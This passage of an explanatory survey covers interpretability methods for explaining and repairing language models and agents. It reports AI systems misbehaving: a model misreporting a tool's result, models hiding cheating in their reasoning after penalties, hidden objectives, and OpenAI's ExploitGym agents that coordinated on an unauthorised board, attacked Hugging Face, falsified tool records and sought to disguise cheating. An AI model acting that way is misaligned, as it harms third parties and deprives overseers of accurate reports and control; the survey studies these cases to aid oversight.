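*JLence*, an unreviewed project on models with up to nine billion weights, also changed all four answers about France. It then tested whether the same swap left the capital of Germany as Berlin, as it should have. The answer stayed Berlin in a seven-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, but the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 gave Beijing a probability of 0.72. In Gemma, the swap seems to have affected European countries in general. The project also couldn't reproduce the result with the Spanish passage, because its models switched to French when they continued the text.

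There is less evidence that the lens reliably detects what a model leaves unsaid. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested this on a model that produces a marker linked to being tested, using lens readings taken just before the answer to predict the marker. Anthropic's way of reading the lens had a median score of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717. Nanda recommends the lens for generating hypotheses but is more doubtful about using it to confirm them.

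In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) present a mathematical analysis indicating that a reading combines predictions of the next few tokens with a small number of concepts. They report that separating the two makes it easier to find the correct intermediate concept.

### What the features leave out

The error term in a sparse autoencoder can be large. It accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the Pythia activations, and removing the errors from the running total severely disrupted the model. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when it replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computation.

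Marks and colleagues deal with this by keeping error terms as separate parts of their circuits, so readers can see how much of the effect is unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later drew circuits for the same kind of profession classifier, which also contained error terms that affected the output. A person can't judge whether an error term carries information about gender, so SHIFT has to leave it in place.

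The features depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, from different random starting points. Only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. Two developers who used SHIFT with different dictionaries might therefore read and remove different features. This need not be a problem if both repairs work on balanced data, but the variation between runs means that a dictionary is not a complete list of the model's concepts.

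In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at recognising harmful requests. A probe on the ordinary activations was almost perfect, even for types of request absent from its training data. Probes that used a few features from a sparse autoencoder did distinctly worse on those new requests. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. AxBench had found similar weaknesses in steering with such features.

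Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. SHIFT supports this view. The original profession classifier was a simple probe, and it failed because the labels didn't distinguish profession from gender. Google DeepMind's probes were trained on labels for exactly the concept they were meant to detect. A developer with good labels should probably start with a probe, but one who doesn't know what the model has learned may need a list of features to read. As of 2026, Nanda still considers sparse autoencoders useful. He expects them to capture more of the important concepts than the Jacobian lens does, but also more noise.

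### Networks that make up for a missing part

Researchers often judge how important part of a model is by removing it, but other parts may then take over some of its function. A 2022 study of GPT-2 found attention components that became active mainly when others with the same function were missing. McGrath and colleagues described this compensation more generally in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

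Suppose that part A adds 4 to the score of the right answer and part B adds 1. If we remove A and B then adds 3 instead of 1, the score falls from 5 to 3. Judged by this drop, A contributed 2, half of its actual contribution. Similarly, a developer who removes the feature producing a behaviour may find that the behaviour continues.

Wang and Reid studied Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times in a row. When they removed the direction for a concept in the question during the second pass only, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct, because later passes rebuilt the concept. When they instead removed the ten word directions that best described the activations, only six of the 42 stayed correct. Removing ten random directions left 87% to 97% of answers correct across the models they tested, so the number of directions removed does not explain the drop.

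Compensation also affected swaps. A swap in only one of the last three passes succeeded in 21% to 29% of trials, compared with 38% when the researchers repeated it in all three. Maintaining a change through the later layers can prevent this recovery, but it also makes the change more likely to disrupt something else.

### Splitting up the weights

Features describe a network's activations but not the weights that compute them. Braun and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, represents the weights as a sum of components. It looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed for each input.

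For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix from the section on weight editing returns each of its two keys unchanged. We can split it into one matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and another with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Each key then needs only one component, and deleting the first component erases what the first key retrieves without affecting what the second retrieves. We could also split the identity matrix into one matrix with the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) and another with the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Both keys would then need both components, so the first split is better by the method's criterion.

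The components should add up to the original weights, so there is no large error term as there is with a sparse autoencoder. If a component had a single recognisable function, a developer could also delete it permanently without running extra code. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made the method more stable and reduced the computation it needs by using components of rank one, the same form as a ROME edit. Both groups tested their methods on small networks whose correct decomposition they largely knew in advance. The correct decomposition of a large language model is unknown, so a developer would have to delete a component and test whether only the intended behaviour changed.

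## Plain-language readings of activations that can be edited (from 2024)

With a sparse autoencoder, someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe activations directly in ordinary sentences or answer questions about them. With natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, people can also edit the description and convert the edit into a change to the activations.

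### Asking questions about activations

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, so researchers can insert an activation recorded from another model in place of a token. Early methods did this with ordinary models, which had never processed such input. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model, the decoder, for the task. They gave the model under study an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during the conversation. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about these activations, such as what tone the assistant was using. Another language model wrote the questions and answers based on the instruction, so nobody had to label the activations by hand.

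Developers can also use the decoder to change the model. They choose the answer they want the decoder to give, calculate which changes to the model's weights would make that answer more likely, and apply them. Pan and colleagues used this to reduce a model's preference for stereotyped sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists among the method's open problems that a decoder may work less well on activations unlike those in its training data.

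Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million more varied examples. Some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words before or after the point where the researchers had recorded the activations. To insert a recorded activation *v*, they add it to the activations *h* of a placeholder token:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

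Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. If the placeholder's activations are (3, 4), their length is 5, and inserting (0, 20) gives (3, 9). Inserting (0, 2) gives the same result, because only the direction of *v* matters. Activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size, are therefore inserted at the same strength.

The researchers tested these "activation oracles" on 20 versions of the open model Gemma 2. Each version gave users hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so it had learned something more general than its training tasks.

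These success rates also mean that the oracle was often wrong, and its training had not taught it to express doubt. Researchers at Anthropic later trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by ten percentage points. If a developer asks whether the model has assumed that the user speaks Russian, the oracle may also say yes because the question makes that answer sound plausible.

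### Answers based on a short list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make such answers easier to check. Their encoder measures how strongly each of 32,768 learned concepts is present in a token's activations, keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder receives only these concepts and the question. The encoder does not receive the question, so the question can't affect which concepts are kept.

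The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder turned the activations for 16 tokens into concepts, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens from those concepts. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about the model's assumptions about a user, such as the user's job or marital status.

When Llama 3.1 8B refuses a harmful request, it usually gives the user's safety as the reason. The decoder's answer was legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. This suggests that the model's stated reason is incomplete, but a developer would have to suppress these concepts in the model itself to see whether it still refuses, because deleting them from the decoder's list would change only the decoder's answer.

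The list can also be hard to interpret. In one conversation, the model had taken the user for a man, but the automatically generated labels for the relevant concepts referred to the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader would have to guess that these concepts stood for men in general.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The decoders above need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser (AV) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

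L = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²,

where *h* is the original activation and *z* is the verbaliser's text. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), each squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, and the share explained is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

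At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start:

1. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises each text up to that point, concentrating on what a language model would need in order to predict the next words.
3. They train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

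After this stage, the share of variance explained is about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions that lead to better reconstructions get a higher reward, which makes them more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions.

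The reconstruction loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The warm start and a penalty on the verbaliser help to keep the text readable. The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

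The descriptions also became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the accuracy of answers based on the descriptions rose from 83% to 86%.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a person can edit a description and use the result for steering. The researchers reconstruct activations from both the original and the edited text and take the difference:

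Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text).

They then add it to the model's activations with a chosen strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

Suppose that *h* is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The model will rhyme with "rabbit" if the first number is positive and with "mouse" if it is negative. The second number represents something the description leaves out. The original text gives (0.5, 0) and the edited text gives (−0.5, 0), so Δ is (−1, 0). With α = 1, the new activations are (−0.4, 0.8), so the rhyme changes and the second number is unchanged. Replacing *h* with the edited reconstruction would lose the second number. With α = 0.5, the result would be (0.1, 0.8), and the rhyme would not change because the first number is still positive.

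Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned rabbits before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and steered only at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually ended with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

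The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house. The plan for the rhyme may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer. Replacing the whole activation had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used the layer where earlier work had found the plan.

The result shows that something in the description affected the rhyme. But the edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely.

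### Changing "rewarded" to "penalised"

A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model always chose an odd number without the formula, but almost always chose an even one when the formula was present. In that case it did not mention the reward, but the descriptions did mention that even numbers earned one.

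The researchers edited these descriptions to state that even numbers were penalised. They took the activation at the end of the formula, averaged the differences from five edited descriptions and added the result at that one token. They repeated the process ten times with new descriptions. The model chose odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and still always answered with a number. The edit included no instruction to write an odd number, so the change probably affected how the model represented the reward.

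However, the original behaviour changed with the size of the reward and other small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The edit is also not a general repair, because it reverses the reward, whereas a developer would want the model to follow the user's request regardless of the reward. If the user had asked for an even number, the same edit might have made the model choose an odd one.

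### Two faults and their causes

The descriptions can also help people decide where to repair a model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where this happened, the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations that each ended in a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model used it, and hardly ever referred to other foreign languages.

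The researchers suspected that in some training examples, the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language. Such examples would train a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found examples like this, which suggests fixing the training data. The most direct test would be to correct the examples, retrain the model and see whether the problem disappears.

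In the other case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the answer was 491 and did not mention the tool's different result. This misrepresented what the tool had returned, although the system prompt had told the model to report results accurately.

According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. References to deception appeared only when it wrote the answer, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive the user. An attribution graph supported their account. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned anything and outweighed a feature for the tool's result. A developer could therefore start by training the model to report disagreements with its tools.

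### How far to trust the descriptions

Descriptions often contain false details. One description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. Another, of a text about Korean history, named a historical source that the text did not mention. The researchers used another language model to check many of the claims in the descriptions and found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

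The reconstructor provides a weaker check on a description's claims. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true.

All these checks concern claims about the input, which people can compare with the original text, but there is no such text for claims about a model's beliefs. The verbaliser may write that the model has recognised a test, but the verbaliser is itself a capable language model and might have inferred this from other information in the activation.

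To examine this problem, the researchers compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from its representation of being tested. These changes should affect how likely a model is to recognise a test. Signs of test awareness in the descriptions generally rose and fell as expected, though some differences were too small to be clear. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs for 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and for less than 1% of the ordinary conversations it examined.

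These percentages are the share of conversations in which at least one of 50 descriptions, taken at random tokens, mentioned a test. They do not measure how often the model "believed" it was in a test. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations would be counted by accident. The method can also miss real cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, it found fewer signs of awareness than appeared in the model's own written reasoning.

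The usefulness of the descriptions also depends on the layer they come from. In an audit of a model with a hidden objective, descriptions from one layer helped auditors find the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without them. The objective did not appear in descriptions from a later layer. The verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words, such as a secret trigger trained into a model.

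The method takes a lot of computing power and produces a lot of text, which limits how much people can read. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens of text. Developers therefore have to choose which tokens to examine, and they may choose the wrong ones.

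### Barez's proposal for corrections by experts

All of these edits to descriptions last only while the developer runs the extra code. In January 2026, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford proposed a research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, for a system that would let experts correct a model permanently by talking to it.

In one of Barez's examples, a patient who has just taken a long flight has a cough and feels out of breath. A medical model diagnoses a lung infection and recommends antibiotics. When the doctor asks why, an AI agent examines the model and reports that features for lung infection are strongly active, while those for air travel and jet lag are inactive. Barez concludes that the model ignored the flight and chose the worst case over a more likely explanation. The doctor can then ask for a correction, which the agent makes in five steps.

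| Step | What researchers have shown | What the proposal still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model | Agents can form and test hypotheses when they audit a model | Evidence that they understand a correction as the doctor meant it |
| Find the internal cause | Features and attribution graphs have revealed causes for selected prompts | A method that works on most of the decisions a doctor might dispute |
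| Choose an edit and predict its side effects | Researchers have compared editing methods on benchmarks | An agent that chooses well for a new fault |
| Make the edit permanent | Weight edits can change single facts, and LatentQA's method can reduce stereotypes | A way to add many corrections without damaging the model |
| Check the result | Tests can cover rewordings, similar cases and general abilities | Tests that cover the cases that matter to future patients |

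Barez has not shown the five steps working together. For the flight example, he suggests steering the relevant features, which would not be permanent.

For permanent changes, he proposes a decoder like LatentQA's. In another example, a doctor objects that a patient's hair colour influenced a surgery recommendation. The agent changes the model's weights until the decoder answers "No" when asked whether hair colour is influencing the decision. The decoder then reads the model's activations on test cases to confirm the repair. But the agent selected the edit to produce this answer, so the answer is weak evidence that the model has stopped using hair colour. Fel and colleagues' cheating probe became unreliable in the same way when they trained a model directly against it.

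It would be better to change the hair colour in the patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes. Barez also plans to test the model's behaviour, including whether it uses substitutes for the information a correction was meant to exclude. For instance, after a correction removes the influence of a patient's age, the model might rely on the date of birth.

He also argues that a successful repair shows that the agent had found the right cause. The weight-editing experiments by Hase and colleagues give reason to doubt this, and the doctor may not discover that the explanation was wrong until a different patient arrives.

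### When experts err or disagree

Barez doesn't discuss a medical problem with the flight example. Jet lag does not normally cause a cough or breathlessness, but a blood clot in the lungs can cause both, and long flights increase the risk of a clot. Such a clot can be fatal, and antibiotics do not treat it. The agent's report would still be useful because it shows that the model ignored the flight. But a doctor who responded by making the model more likely to diagnose jet lag could make it more dangerous for every later patient with these symptoms.

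Even a correct objection can lead to a bad permanent change. Suppose the model diagnoses an infection in 100 similar patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor sees one of the other 20 and has the model stop diagnosing infections in such cases. This corrects the diagnosis for that patient but makes the model wrong about the 80. To avoid this, the doctor would need to say what makes the patient different, and the agent would need to limit the edit to patients who share that difference. The conditions of MYCIN's Rule 383 required the same kind of judgement.

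Two experts may also give opposite corrections. Barez acknowledges that his system needs a way to handle such disagreements, and that it could absorb the biases of the people who correct it. He suggests consulting a varied group of experts and watching for gradual changes in the model. These steps may reveal a disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose correction applies. Individually reasonable corrections could also combine to cause a new fault.

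Barez proposes keeping every correction as a question and answer, so that developers can combine the work of, say, 20 experts and use it to train later models. If the records also included each correction's author, the case and the reason, as TEIRESIAS's did, other doctors could review a correction before it became permanent. If a mistake were found later, developers could restore an earlier copy of the model and use the records to reapply only the good corrections.

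## Explaining and repairing long runs of language-model agents (from 2025)

An agent built on a language model may call the model hundreds of times during one task. At each step, the model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a message or a request to use a tool, such as a web browser. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the record. Some systems divide the task among several agents that send each other messages. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues warn in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) that small errors early in a run can grow as later decisions build on them.

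Suppose an agent has to write a report on a company's sales in euros. At step 7, it notes that the figures in a file are in dollars, when they are actually in euros. At step 150, it converts them from dollars to euros at the correct exchange rate, so the report is wrong. An explanation of step 150 would show sound arithmetic based on the agent's own note. The developer has to find the note and work out why the agent did not correct it by step 150.

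### Failures that develop over many steps

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues distinguish surface-level from trajectory-level failures in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*. A surface-level failure is a mistake in one output, such as a badly formed command or a wrong fact. A trajectory-level failure develops over several steps. Each output may look reasonable, but the agent has settled on a plan that cannot work, drifted from its goal or carried on despite evidence that it should stop.

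They argue that methods such as causal tracing and sparse autoencoders work mainly on surface-level failures. These methods look for a few responsible parts in a single forward pass of the network, whereas an agent's decision can depend on much of a long record. Many also compare nearly identical inputs, but two agent runs that differ by a single action soon lead to different web pages. The methods also examine only the model, although the same computation can succeed on one website and fail on another.

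The paper's example is a web agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agent received a list of the possible actions on each page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions referred to something that was not on the list, such as a search box that did not exist. Strengthening or weakening groups of components corrected at most 8.9% of these mistakes. A probe could predict a mistake before the model had written anything, with a score of 0.80 (0.5 is chance). Steering along a direction found by a probe removed up to 85% of the mistakes, but it also turned 7% of the valid actions into mistakes. The repair worked much less well when the same list was in a different format.

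This is limited evidence about trajectories. An action missing from the list is visible in a single output, and the probe read activations from the same step, so its success does not show that the mistake began earlier in the run.

### What developers can inspect and change

In *From Models to Systems*, Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation of an agent should also cover which tools it used and how their results affected what it did next. Developers can find much of this in the agent's records, and each kind of record suggests a different repair. The table uses the sales report as an example.

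| Part of the system | What to inspect | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task and the messages between agents | State that the company reports in euros |
| Tools | Each request and its result | Make the file reader return the currency with every figure |
| Memory | Saved notes and when they changed | Correct the note about dollars |
| Surrounding program | The log of actions and checks | Require a check of the currency before any conversion |
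| Model | Its chain of thought and activations | Train it to verify units |

Correcting the note repairs one report. Changing the file reader also protects later reports, and the developer can test it without retraining the model.

### Searching the log for the decisive step

Finding the step to correct takes a lot of reading. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it. They defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, and counted the earliest if there were several. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

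GPT-4o then searched the same logs. It named the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once (53.5% correct), and the step most accurately when it went through the log one step at a time (14.2%). On the shorter logs, with at most ten steps, random guessing would have found the right step 19% of the time. On the longest, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in naming the step was close to zero. Two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not reliably do better.

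Some of these low scores reflect problems with the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the expert's label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could have its own decisive error. In one run, two agents shared responsibility for the failure. A coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

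The experts had also identified decisive errors by reading the logs, although a decisive error is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected. Developers can test that directly if they can restart the agent.

### Restarting from one step

In counterfactual replay, developers load the agent's saved state from just before a step they suspect caused a failure. They rerun the agent from there, with the step's original content in some runs and corrected content in others, and compare the success rates.

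Here is an invented result for the sales report. With the original note at step 7, 3 of 20 runs succeed, because the agent sometimes notices the currency later. With a corrected note, 14 of 20 succeed. The estimated effect is

14/20 − 3/20 = 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55.

The developer needs the unchanged reruns because a language model's choices vary by chance. Without those reruns, the developer would have credited the correction with the three successes that happen anyway. Even with 20 runs of each version, a 95% confidence interval for the effect extends from roughly 0.25 to 0.75, so the correction almost certainly helps, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

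More runs would narrow this range, but the 40 reruns already add about 7,700 steps if each run lasts 200 steps. Testing every step this way would take far more computation and would also produce false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold, a developer who tests 40 steps that have no effect should expect about two to appear important.

The agent's environment may also have changed since the original run. A website may have new content, or the agent may already have sent an email that it cannot unsend. Developers can replay saved tool results, but only until the agent makes a request that was not in the original run. Rerunning the agent in a copy of the environment is safer and prevents it from sending the email again. If the agent must use a live website, alternating between original and corrected runs makes it less likely that a change to the site will affect only one group.

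Step 7 may not be the only cause, even if correcting it has a large effect. Requiring a currency check at step 100 might also lead to 14 successes in 20 runs. Each correction would then have an effect of 0.55. These effects add up to more than 1, so they cannot be shares of the blame. The wording of a correction can also exaggerate the effect of the original mistake. For example, a note saying that the figures are in euros "and need no conversion" does some of the agent's later work for it.

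### How often an edited rerun succeeds

DoVer automates much of this procedure. A language model divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and suggests what went wrong in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction at the point of the suspected error, and the agents continue from there. Ma and colleagues ran every edited version three times. They counted a diagnosis as supported if at least two runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two runs but made little or no progress. If the agents did not follow the edit, the result was usually inconclusive.

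| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (general questions, mixed difficulty) | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA (easiest level) | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

A different agent system succeeded in 49% of its reruns on mathematics problems. By contrast, asking the model to criticise and revise its final answer repaired none of the 26 failed runs in the mixed GAIA set. By the end of a run, the agents had often moved too far from the original mistake for a correction to help.

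Ma and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original failure, so some successes may have come just from trying again. DoVer's test also uses only three runs. With the rates from the sales report, a useless correction would pass about 6% of the time, and the real correction would fail about 22% of the time.

The refuted diagnoses are useful because a log alone could not have ruled them out. In one case, DoVer's hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a file. The agent opened the file when instructed to, but the run still failed, since it had already opened the file in the original run. Inconclusive results can also lead to repairs. One edit told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

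The method needs enough recorded information to restart the agents, which a log of messages alone does not provide. The published logs from the earlier study lacked this information, so Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures. Adding checkpoints to the two agent systems took considerable engineering work. Other groups have trained specialised models to find faulty steps. These models could improve DoVer's initial diagnoses, but a developer would still have to test those diagnoses.

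### The chain of thought as an explanation

The chain of thought often seems to give a quicker answer. If the sales agent wrote at step 7 that it saw no currency sign and would assume dollars, the developer has a likely cause. To check, the developer can add a euro sign to the file and restart the agent from just before it reads the file.

Models' explanations can leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases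 and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so a developer relying on the written reasoning would usually have missed the cause.

Researchers can use a form of replay to test the reasons a model writes down. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) replaced single sentences in a chain of thought, let the model continue many times, and measured how the final answers changed. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered earlier work tended to have the largest effects. This method can show that a written sentence matters, but it cannot reveal a cause the model never wrote down. Describing a model's activations in plain language may suggest some of these causes.

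Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can detect such behaviour from its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A mention of cheating in a chain of thought is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than its absence is of honest work.

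### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

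OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could follow a plan from one agent to the next.

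The first public explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would help them pass the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, writes that the agents had found a general way to produce correct flags within four hours. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

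METR looked more closely at motive by examining the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
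| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR considers the two motives hard to separate, because an agent could study another agent's run to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still names looking up solutions as a primary motive, but adds that many agents were still attacking days after they had found the correct flag. This supports METR's account, since an agent that wanted only the flag would have had no reason to continue.

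METR is cautious about the percentages. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. One analyst invented differences between two datasets, and the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no clear case of an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

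The records had gaps and false entries. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents falsified the record of a tool's use. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden falsifications. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, apart from omissions marked in the text, this did not affect its main conclusions.

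The investigators could not use replay to test the motive because OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95% of the agents and METR had no access to it. With access, they could have restarted some agents from just before those agents joined the attack and told them that the scorer checked only the flag. If METR is right about the motive, many of these agents would probably have submitted their flags and stopped.

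### What OpenAI changed

In an earlier repair, OpenAI's security team began on July 5 to close a known weakness, remove exposed credentials and rebuild an internal server that agents had overloaded. This also erased an earlier message board, whose importance the people in charge had not recognised. The repair did not address the agents' tendency to build such boards, and by July 8 they had created a new one.

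OpenAI later reviewed old chains of thought to find how this tendency arose in the model's training. It found that attempts to find hidden files or probe the limits of tools had become more frequent during one training run, and that training had then reinforced them. It believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. The tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

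OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. It also announced better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development and more computing power for monitoring chains of thought. Isolation should limit the damage whether agents are looking for solutions or for the scorer. Telling agents exactly how the scorer works would help only if METR is right about their motive. Monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down their intentions.

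## Tests of whether explanations help to repair faults

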